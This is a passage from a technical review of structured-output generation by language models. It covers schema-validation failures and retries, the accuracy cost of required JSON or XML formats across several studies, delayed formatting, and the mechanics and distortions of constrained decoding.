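Relaxing the identifier pattern worked less well. Four of eight invalid identifiers had failed because they started with a digit. When Verma allowed a leading digit, two GPT-5.6 models stopped failing for that reason, but identifiers longer than 31 characters still failed. The pattern includes the length limit, so Pydantic reports an overlong identifier as a pattern violation. A developer who sees that error might change the permitted characters when the problem is the length.

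Verma also tried two stricter prompts on Haiku 4.5. One said that the response "MUST begin with {" and that the program would reject anything else. The other showed one correct and one incorrect example. The table gives percentages of attempts, including retries.

| | Original prompt | Stricter wording | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 64.9 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| Had a fence | 49.0 | 33.9 | 25.0 |
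| Length violation, as recorded | 14.4 | 16.4 | 22.7 |
| Length violation, including hidden ones | 37.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |

The examples removed the fences. Overlong text stayed about as common as before, counting the hidden violations, but more of it was recorded because fences no longer hid it. The table is weak evidence about which prompt is best, because the new prompts ran later and on only 30 questions each.

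*Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes five days of building a word game with models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters running on phones, where better prompts reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. At first most outputs had code fences, and about 20 to 30 percent still did after the prompt prohibited them. Between 30 and 50 percent of the words had the wrong number of letters. Stricter wording and concrete examples reduced this to 10 to 15 percent, which was still too many for a game, so Oliveira took the words from a prepared list and asked the model only for hints. These figures are a developer's estimates, but the solution is useful more widely because a model can't break the schema in a field it doesn't write.

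### Does the error message help?

Every retry in Verma's pipeline included the error message, so the study can't separate the effect of the message from that of another try. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k retries passes is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

First attempts passed 90.5 percent of the time, excluding Haiku 4.5. If each retry without feedback independently passed at that rate, three retries would repair 99.9 percent of failures. Retries with feedback repaired 228 of 229, or 99.6 percent, which is not evidence that the feedback helped. Retries without feedback would probably do worse than the estimate, though, because failures tend to cluster on difficult inputs and some of these models ran at temperature zero, where repeating the same prompt usually gives the same answer.

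Haiku 4.5's results are better evidence that feedback helps. All 475 of its first attempts had a fence, so asking again with the same prompt would almost certainly have produced another fence. After the error message, 310 of 475 attempts had no fence. But a general message that the output was wrong might have worked as well as the specific error.

Studies of other tasks have included the missing comparison. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Yuvraj Verma, 2026) gave small models 378 programming tasks and up to eight retries for each failure. Some retries repeated the original prompt. Others added the failed program with either a notice that it was wrong or its test results. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

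| Model | No retries | Same prompt again | Failed program shown | Failed program and test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 |

Retrying with feedback raised the smallest model's score by 12 points over no retries, but simply asking again raised it by 6 points more. When models could see their failed program, 33 to 68 percent of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14 percent when they started fresh. The disadvantage of feedback relative to asking again shrank as the models improved and was no longer significant for the 7B model.

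On mathematical proofs in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), DeepSeek-Prover also solved more problems when it started again (34 of 137) than when it saw its failed attempt with the correct error message (12). *Failing to Explore* (2026) also found that retrying without showing the error worked better on search tasks with structured outputs, because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the error.

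These results may not carry over to schema deviations, because an error message such as "at most 400 characters" specifies what to change, while a failed test shows only that the program is wrong. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested how much such specific feedback helps, using 50 text adventure games. In each game, a model had up to four attempts to submit a plan of valid commands. The table shows how many games two models won with different error messages.

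| Error message | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error | 14 | 8 |
| Which command failed | 18 | 9 |
| Which command failed, and which ones were allowed | 36 | 29 |

Writing the full message as prose worked about as well as writing it as JSON. For the extractor, a useful message would therefore state that `label` must be `payment` or `refund`, not just that it is invalid. Pydantic's messages include this detail, but only after the object parses, which is another reason to remove fences first.

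The advice in a message can help even if it doesn't match the failure. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for a simulated robot arm. Starting again without advice repaired 68.3 percent of 252 failures within five retries. Adding short instructions chosen for the error, such as to grasp an object before lifting it, repaired 85.3 percent, and adding instructions chosen for a different error repaired 86.1 percent. In a separate test, first-attempt success rose from 19.3 to 36.9 percent when the first prompt included such instructions and a slightly different request.

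In those successful retries, the prompt included the advice but not the model's failed program. When the prompt included the program and the model had to edit it, the model repaired only 21.4 percent. Amit Verma's pipeline always included the failed output. A developer could try adding only the error message to the original prompt, which would keep the useful information and might make the model less likely to repeat itself. Most of these controlled studies used small models, so the best approach for a model like Sonnet 5 is still unknown.

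Evidence from data extraction favors specific feedback but is less well controlled. *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Amazon that checks for missing fields, values absent from the source text and broken schema rules, then tells the model what it found. Within the first retry, it cut extraction errors by 92 percent compared with a system that simply asked again. The new system also detects more kinds of error, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of better messages. The extra checks and retries raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average time on web pages from 9 to 26 seconds.

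### When a repaired output is still wrong

None of Amit Verma's figures measure whether an output's content was correct. A model can meet a length limit by cutting an important fact, and the log will still record a successful repair.

*Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) illustrates the risk that retries will make a correct value wrong. Retries brought three open models to more than 98 percent compliance with a medical schema, using an average of only 1.11 to 1.20 calls per case. The paper emphasizes that no output went from valid to invalid, which was guaranteed because the loop retried only invalid outputs. One of the remaining failures was a dose in mg/kg/hour, a real medical unit, but the schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". To follow the error message, a model would have had to replace the correct unit with a wrong one, which could be dangerous.

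### Records from production

Amit Verma's logged outputs come from benchmark questions and from schemas that one person wrote for two vendors' models. A company with other documents and limits would see a different mix of failures. Data from commercial use cover far more calls, but in less detail.

OpenRouter forwards requests to companies that host language models, often several for the same model. Since August 2025 it has checked billions of tool calls. According to its *Auto Exacto* documentation, OpenRouter counts a request as failed if any tool call in it has invalid JSON, a missing or unknown tool name, or arguments that break the schema. It doesn't count calls cut off by the customer's own token limit, and calls to tools without a usable schema always pass the schema check. The true failure rate for customers is therefore probably somewhat higher than the rate OpenRouter measures.

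When OpenRouter began to favor hosts with better records, the error rate fell from about 8 percent to about 1 percent for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6 to 3.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b (Oliva 2026, *Auto Exacto*). These figures come from the company's announcement of its own feature, and they compare traffic before and after the change, so the requests may have differed too. But a drop this large for the same models suggests that many of the errors came from the hosts' software. Oliva most often blames the parsers that turn a model's text into a tool call.

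*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, traces such errors to their causes. It reports that the model Kimi K2 made 1,286 tool calls without a schema error on its developer's own service. The same test on vLLM produced only 248 calls, 30 of them invalid. vLLM had left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. An empty message in the history also put stray code in the prompt, and a strict parser discarded calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual form.

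After these fixes, 318 of Kimi K2's 1,325 tool calls on vLLM were still invalid. Some named tools from earlier in the conversation that were no longer available. The developer's service prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet offer for these calls. Much of the difference between vLLM and the developer's service came from the software around the model, but a company that saw such errors in its logs could easily have blamed the model or an unusual input.

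## Controlled comparisons: what a required format does to reasoning

Logged calls show how often outputs break a format, but not whether the format made their content worse. To find out, researchers give a model the same questions twice, once in free text and once with a required format. The format cost is

format cost = accuracy in free text − accuracy with the format.

A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right in free text and 84 right in JSON has a format penalty of 6 percentage points. A negative penalty means the format helped. Other things often change along with the format, such as prompt length or the space left for reasoning, and these changes cause most of the disagreement between studies.

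### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are long out of date. The table shows results, in percent, for four of them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Right in free text | Right in JSON | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
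| LLaMA 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions weaken reasoning. They ruled out unreadable answers as the main cause because Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced almost none. But for Claude 3 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B, the share of unreadable answers was nearly as large as the loss of accuracy. Scores also rose when another model repaired the broken outputs, so broken JSON, not bad reasoning, probably caused much of the loss for these two models.

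Another loss came from the order of the fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7 percent in free text when asked to join the last letters of four names, but only 1.8 percent in JSON mode, where it always wrote the answer before the reason. However, JSON mode raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 41.6 to 84.9 percent on a task that required choosing among 49 diseases.

In *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), Will Kurt objected that the prompts were not comparable. Kurt works for .txt, which builds software for structured generation. One JSON-mode prompt told the model "You must use the tool" but mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. When Kurt reran three tasks with better prompts, LLaMA 3 8B scored slightly higher with enforced structure than without it on all three: 78 percent versus 77, 77 versus 73, and 44 versus 41.

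Kurt's numbers don't settle the question either. On the letter puzzles, the 73 percent came from a prompt that asked for JSON but didn't enforce it. The four-point gain, which is six answers out of 150, therefore measures the effect of enforcing JSON, not of asking for it. A fair test has to vary the request and the enforcement separately.

### Separating the request from the enforcement

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of ten models and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The models solved competition math problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. Each output needed only two parts, the reasoning and the answer, and could run to 8,192 tokens. The prompts described the format, gave two examples of it, or did both, and each type ran with and without constrained decoding.

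The researchers gave credit for correct answers even when they broke the required format. For math, they first used a program to extract the answers, but it missed many correct ones in the formatted outputs. When they used a language model to judge the answers instead, the average drop in math scores from requiring a format shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent drop had come from the scoring method.

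The table shows the average format cost in points over all three tasks. Negative numbers are gains.

| Model | Accuracy in free text (%) | Cost when requested | Cost when also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 72.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Olmo3-7B | 67.7 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
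| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | −2.5 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | −2.5 | −4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models have public weights, and all of them lost accuracy on average. Lee and colleagues applied McNemar's test to 144 comparisons between free text and a format for these models. They found 76 significant differences, 72 of them losses. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about seven significant differences, split evenly between gains and losses. Losses were common in math (40 of 48 comparisons) and logic (26 of 48) but rare in science (6 of 48), where a small loss is hard to detect with only 198 questions.

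The three newest closed models did no worse on average when the prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast improved, mostly on the logic puzzles, where the required reasoning field may have made them work through the clues more carefully. Their developers don't disclose how they trained them, so the study can't explain why these models do better.

### Does the loss come from the prompt or the decoder?

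Across the six open models, accuracy was 61.5 percent in free text, 57.3 percent when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7 percent when the software also enforced it. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by less than 2 more. Enforcement also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. In a narrower test on 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and 36 of those showed it with the prompt alone.

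That count shows where a loss begins, but not how much enforcement adds to it. For math in JSON, the published figures give an average loss of 6.6 points when the format is only requested and 11.0 when it is enforced. SmolLM3-3B's loss nearly doubled, from 11.9 to 22.8 points. A developer who uses a small open model for calculations in JSON therefore has reason to test it with and without enforcement.

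Other work attributes more of the harm to enforcement. Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, titles a chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, but often hurt instruction-tuned ones. In a test of Gemini described in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, schema enforcement alone lowered accuracy from 97.15 to 86.18 percent on puzzles about swapped objects. Enforcing a format that the prompt doesn't describe may be especially harmful; Lee and colleagues excluded this setting from their study because it produced incoherent text.

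To explain why a request alone matters, Lee and colleagues point to the length of the answers. They compared about 110,000 pairs, and 71 percent of the formatted answers were shorter than their free-text versions. The median change was a loss of 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong where the format had changed the length the most, in either direction.

Overall, 24.1 percent of correct free-text answers became wrong when the prompt asked for a format. That is about 15 of every 100 questions. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so roughly 11 of every 100 must have changed from wrong to right. The models answered each question once at temperature 1, so some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs.

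A format can change answers even when no reasoning is involved. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models made an arbitrary choice, such as naming a tree. Asking for a serialization format lowered the average surprisal, which is higher for rarer answers, from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so the chosen answers were about 16 percent more common on a geometric average. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually, but all six moved toward the most popular answer. Accuracy doesn't measure this effect because every tree is a correct answer.

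### Longer schemas

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no loss in *The Format Tax*, but it did very badly two months later in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), which gave four models 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long. Besides answering, the model had to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list possible pitfalls, verify each step and suggest another way to check the result.

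Such a prompt could lower accuracy simply because it requires so much information. Fan therefore wrote a control prompt that required the same information in ordinary prose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Short free-text prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
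| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with all three. The other two models lost about 8 points when given the extra instructions, and far more when they also had to write JSON. On the easier GSM8K problems, requiring JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points.

Fan's explanation is that writing valid JSON and solving a problem compete for a model's limited capacity, so a model near its limit makes mistakes when it has to do both. A regression across four models and four sets of harder questions supports this, because requiring JSON reduced accuracy more for models that had done worse on the other sets. But capacity is hard to measure. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were about equally accurate in free text, so accuracy alone would not have predicted which of them would fail when JSON was required.

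### Truncated answers

Truncation is a simpler explanation for most of Haiku 4.5's loss. The main experiment limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, and 49 of Haiku's 100 JSON answers reached that limit before they were complete. Of these, 45 were wrong. The published counts imply that nearly all of the 51 complete answers were right, though they may have been for easier problems.

When Fan raised the output limit to 4,096 tokens, Haiku's accuracy in JSON rose from 52.5 to 81.7 percent. At 8,192 tokens, 2 percent of answers were still cut off, but accuracy reached 84.0 percent, higher than the 80.7 percent for the prose prompt, which apparently ran with the lower limit. The original 28-point gap between prose and JSON is therefore weak evidence of how well Haiku reasons in JSON.

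Verma shows that this effect can be large even when the format doesn't change. Raising Qwen3-8B's token limit from 256 to 512 on GSM8K increased its accuracy from 51.6 to 92.0 percent and reduced the share of answers cut off from 59.2 to 3.0 percent.

Haiku needs more tokens because its answers are longer. On problems that both Claude models solved in free text, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. Fan sorted Haiku's JSON errors by type and found that 57 percent were missing reasoning, which Fan attributes to Haiku stopping early to fill in the fields. But half the answers were cut off, so many of those errors may have occurred because Haiku ran out of tokens.

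Fan reports no parse failures, but truncated JSON isn't valid JSON. When the scoring program couldn't read the final answer field, it took the last number in the text. A validator in a company's pipeline would have rejected about half of Haiku's outputs, which would at least have made the failure visible.

Truncation can't explain GPT-4o-mini's results. None of its JSON answers reached the output limit, and quadrupling that limit raised its accuracy only from 34 to 36 percent. This is the study's best evidence of a real conflict between formatting and reasoning, although the model was released in 2024.

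### How much the schema asks for

Fan also varied the schema on the same 100 problems. The minimal version required only the answer, the light version added one reasoning field, and the medium version required an approach and a list of steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Free text | Minimal | Light | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
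| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

The light schema barely affected any model's performance. GPT-4o did far worse without the reasoning field because it had to answer immediately. The other models did only slightly worse, perhaps because they wrote out some reasoning despite the instruction to return only JSON. The full schema was ten times as long as the medium one and had more fields and deeper nesting, so the test can't show which of these differences lowered performance.

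Sonnet 4.6's 93.0 percent with the full schema is also in doubt. When Fan repeated that test later, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent, while its results in free text and with the light and medium schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. That is possible, but anyone using the service at that time would still get worse results with the longest schema. The claim that strong models can handle any schema therefore depends on a result that failed to replicate.

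Fan's tests of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, are suggestive at most. On 133 competition problems, its accuracy fell from 96.2 percent in free text to 91.0 percent in JSON. Ten answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right (McNemar's test, p = 0.092). Pooling these problems with a set of science questions lowered the p-value to 0.024, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the results.

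### Forced function calls

Fan also compared function calling, another name for tool calling, with other ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Correct (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60 | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51 | 436 |
| Full schema in the prompt | 34 | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10 | 328 |

When the software forced a function call, the model wrote the parameters without reasoning first. Given the choice, the model used the function for only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57 percent overall. GPT-4o often wrote out its reasoning before calling the function in the same reply, and it also scored 57 percent, about the same as in free text. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from preventing the model from reasoning first, not from the function call itself.

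### Why Haiku 4.5 failed in only one study

The two studies of Haiku 4.5 differ in problem difficulty, schema length and token limit. Fan's additional tests separate these factors fairly well. The table gives Haiku's accuracy in percent.

| Study and problems | Schema | Token limit | Free text | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 500 of mixed difficulty | Two fields | 8,192 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
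| Fan, 100 of the hardest | Two fields | 2,048 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Fan, 100 of the hardest | Full | 2,048 | 88.7 | 52.5 |
| Fan, 100 of the hardest | Full | 8,192 | 88.7 | 84.0 |

Difficulty alone can't explain the large loss, because Haiku did well on the hardest problems with a two-field schema, apparently under the lower token limit. With the full schema, it recovered most of its accuracy once the limit was high enough for it to finish. The large loss required both a long schema and a low limit. Harder problems presumably contributed by needing longer solutions, since Haiku lost no accuracy on GSM8K even with the full schema.

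The remaining gap of 4.7 points could be a small effect of the format, an effect of the extra instructions or partly chance. The 84.0 percent figure is uncertain by 3.4 points either way. Neither study tested the full schema on easier competition problems with a high limit, so the data don't show what caused the gap.

### Forty-eight scenarios

*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on eight sets of questions, including math, letter puzzles, credit decisions and code. It compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML, using a simple schema with a reasoning field and an answer field, and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

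The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each counted at two significance thresholds, 0.05 and 0.1. Two combinations showed an effect at the 0.05 threshold, where chance alone would produce about one, and three did at 0.1, where chance would produce about two. One of the three effects was a gain, from 94.0 to 97.7 percent on letter puzzles in YAML.

Yuan and colleagues ran every comparison with five versions of the instructions, which cast the model as an expert, chef, detective, judge or artist. They converted each version's McNemar result into a z-score and combined the five with Stouffer's method. For k scores with correlation ρ, the combined score is

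Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ).

The correlation matters because all five versions used the same questions. The researchers assumed a value of 0.3. For JSON on puzzles about swapped objects, where accuracy fell from 99.2 to 96.5 percent, that assumption gives a p-value of 0.030. A correlation of 0.1 would give 0.007, and 0.5 would give 0.063, which is no longer significant at the stricter threshold.

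Some question sets were too small to detect a fairly large effect. On 40 questions about computer operations, GPT-4o scored 25 percent in free text and 33 percent in JSON, and the study counts this as no effect. The larger sets give better evidence. On 1,782 statements about credit decisions, accuracy in JSON was within about one percentage point of accuracy in free text.

These results agree with Fan's light schema, which did not reduce GPT-4o's performance on hard math, but a far longer schema, like Fan's full one, could still reduce it. Yuan and colleagues also found more format effects in small models (in 7 of 24 scenarios) and consistently little effect on the reasoning model o3.

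### Format cost and distribution shift

None of these studies measured how far the inputs were from a model's training data. They varied the format and the difficulty, but a problem's difficulty doesn't determine whether it is familiar to the model. GSM8K and MATH have also been public since 2021, so the models may have trained on some of the questions. A required format may plausibly reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar inputs, since they may need more reasoning and a format can leave less room for it, but this is an inference.

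The closest evidence concerns an unfamiliar format. On math problems, GPT-5.4-nano was 2.2 points more accurate with enforced JSON than with free text. With enforced XML, its accuracy fell by 59.4 points. It often skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano didn't have this problem with the same XML prompt. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model on structured output mainly in JSON and that the skill didn't transfer to XML. An XML validator would accept the placeholder, so the output is valid but wrong.

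A direct test would measure the format cost on familiar and unfamiliar inputs and subtract:

extra cost of the shift = format cost on new inputs − format cost on familiar inputs.

Suppose requiring the schema lowers the invoice extractor's accuracy by 1 point on English invoices and 6 points on German credit notes. The schema then lowers accuracy by 5 points more on the new documents than on the old ones, in addition to any drop in free-text accuracy. The company could measure this with four sets of outputs: each type of document, with and without the schema.

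### Delayed formatting

If a required format interferes with reasoning, one remedy is delayed formatting, in which the model reasons first and fills in the schema afterwards. Tam and colleagues tried an early version, in which a model answered in free text and then converted its answer to the required format. Most models scored almost the same as with free text alone, though LLaMA 3 8B sometimes made mistakes in the conversion.

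Lee and colleagues tested two ways to let a model reason before it formats its answer. In one, the first prompt doesn't mention a format, and a second prompt asks the model to put its answer into one. In the other, the model reasons in a hidden phase before it writes the formatted answer. The table shows the average drop in math scores, in points, from requiring a format. For hidden reasoning, the baseline is free text also written after hidden reasoning.

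| Model | Format at once | Two calls | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Olmo3-7B | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 6 | −1 | 0 |

Both methods recovered most of the lost accuracy. Across all three tasks, using two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with immediate formatting and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

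Part of that 9.2 points comes from hidden reasoning helping with the problem itself rather than the format, since it also raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on free-text math from 84.4 to 93.7 percent. But it lowered Olmo3-7B's accuracy on free-text logic puzzles from 69.3 to 51.7 percent, perhaps because the reasoning used up the token limit.

In the two-call results, several models did better after conversion than in free text, by up to 8 points on the science questions. Converting an answer shouldn't make it more accurate, but the second call may have completed unfinished answers or stated them in a form that the scoring program could find. If so, the free-text scores were somewhat too low, and the required format lowers accuracy by more than the published figure.

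Fan tested delayed formatting within a single reply, where the model first reasons in prose and then writes the JSON object. Recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that the delay restores:

recovery = (delayed − immediate) / (free text − immediate).

Haiku 4.5 scored 89.0 percent in free text, 54.3 percent with immediate formatting and 82.0 percent with delayed formatting, so the delay recovered about 80 percent of the loss. For GPT-4o-mini, it recovered 87 percent. GPT-4o scored higher with the delay (58.3 percent) than in free text (53.0 percent), and Fan suggests the clearer two-phase instructions may be the reason.

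However, the delayed prompt also used a much simpler schema, with three main fields. That schema resembles the medium one, with which Haiku scored 86.0 percent without any delay, so the simpler schema could account for Haiku's whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini's results are more convincing evidence that the delay helps, because it scored 56.7 percent with the delay and only 47.1 percent with the medium schema. The two-call results of Lee and colleagues are stronger evidence for delayed formatting because Lee and colleagues kept the target format the same.

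Delaying the format with a second call takes longer and uses about twice as many tokens. A single reply with prose before the object will fail validation unless a program extracts the JSON. Lee and colleagues also expect a required format to hurt simple extraction less than the reasoning tasks they tested, so an ordinary English invoice may not need a second call.

A credit note with several deductions might require some calculation. The extractor's schema already puts the explanation before the label and the total, but the 200-character limit leaves little room to work anything out. The company could raise the limit or move the calculation to an earlier call. The earlier call should already state the total as 1234.50, because otherwise the call that fills in the schema still has to interpret "1.234,50" and could make the same mistake as before.

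## Constrained decoding: the mechanism and its tests

A model that reasons first and formats later can still break the schema in its final answer. Constrained decoding can prevent this by blocking tokens that would break the schema.

### Masking one token at a time

Before generation starts, a program called an engine compiles the schema into rules that it can apply as the text grows. For a simple schema, the rules can be a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a list of the characters that lead from one state to the next. Such a machine can't track nested brackets if there is no limit on their depth, so some engines use a grammar and a parser that records which brackets are still open.

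The software then repeats these steps until the object is complete:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The engine works out which tokens can still lead to a valid object.
3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token and adds it to the text, and the engine moves to its next state.

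If h is the text so far, including the prompt, and A(h) is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token t gets the new probability

q(t | h) = p(t | h) / α(h),

where α(h) is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose the invoice extractor has to return only a label for the German credit note. With invented probabilities, three of the steps might look like this:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Allowed | After masking |
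|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Markdown fence 0.60, `{` 0.30, `Here` 0.10 | `{` | `{` 1.00 |
| `{"label": "` | `credit` 0.50, `refund` 0.30, `payment` 0.10, others 0.10 | `refund`, `payment` | `refund` 0.75, `payment` 0.25 |
| `{"label": "refund` | `"` 0.90, `ed` 0.10 | `"` | `"` 1.00 |

Masking prevents the model from outputting the code fence or the unlisted label `credit`. The model still has a one-in-four chance of outputting the wrong label, `payment`, because the schema allows it.

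The method works with any model that generates text token by token, but the software needs the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that services such as OpenAI's did not give customers this access. Customers of such a service therefore depend on the provider to do the masking.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

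Suppose the extractor is about to write its explanation, which may have at most 200 characters. Token A, with probability 0.6, begins a detailed explanation, and token B, with probability 0.4, begins a brief one. Without masking, the model would go on to produce a valid object 10 percent of the time after A and 90 percent of the time after B. Among valid objects, the share that begin with A is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14.

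With masking, the model still picks A 60 percent of the time, because the output can still become a valid object after A. When the detailed explanation reaches 200 characters, the engine allows only a closing quotation mark, so the explanation stops mid-sentence.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, describe the general problem. To sample valid outputs in the proportions the model itself would produce them, the software should weight each token t by

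p(t | h) × c(h, t),

where c(h, t) is the probability that the model, writing freely after t, would end up with a valid output. Masking replaces c with 1 if a valid ending exists and 0 if none does, however unlikely the ending is.

In their example, Mixtral-8x7B was asked to write a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it did so about 90 percent of the time without constraints. The researchers then used masking to enforce a grammar that allows any five-digit string starting with 1 but only one string starting with 0, which is 00000. Only 30 percent of the masked outputs ended in 1. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, and after that it could only write 00000.

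Masking changes an output only where the model would otherwise have picked a forbidden token, so it can do harm only on outputs that would have broken the schema anyway. If the extractor breaks the schema in 1 percent of its outputs on English invoices and 30 percent on German credit notes, exact masking can lower its accuracy by at most 1 point on the invoices and 30 points on the credit notes. This limit is no help with a model that puts a fence around every answer, because masking then has to change every output.

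### Correcting the distortion

Grammar-aligned decoding samples only valid outputs, in the same relative proportions as the model would produce them. The simplest way to do this is to let the model write freely, discard any invalid output and try again with the same prompt. This is practical when most outputs are valid, as with the extractor on English invoices, but not for grammars the model rarely satisfies. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) found that only 2 of 500 test scripts Llama-3.1-8B wrote for a database program were valid.

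Park and colleagues propose an algorithm called ASAp, which uses masking but learns from each output. It records how much probability the mask removed while generating the output and uses this to lower its estimates of c. After producing 00000 once, ASAp has recorded that the model would almost never stop after exactly five zeros, so it makes an opening 0 much less likely next time.

Mistral-7B generated 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems. On one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 for plain masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct samples and plain masking produced 363. ASAp had no strong overall effect on how many problems the model could solve.

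Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start with an output generated with masking, keep a random length of its beginning, and regenerate the rest with masking. They accept or reject the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model and how likely masked regeneration is to turn one into the other. Every version is valid, and with enough repetitions the samples approach the correct proportions.

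A faster correction is to estimate c in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 unconstrained outputs from a model for each grammar and recorded which were valid. They then trained a small statistical model to predict validity from the next token and the engine's current state. On 14 grammars for short formulas, this reduced the average KL divergence from the correct proportions to about a quarter of its value under masking. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The method took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one output.

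These results measure how well a method preserves the model's output probabilities, which is useful for generating varied test cases. They don't show that the outputs are more often correct. If the extractor assigns a high probability to 1.2345 as the total on the credit note, a perfect correction will preserve that mistake.

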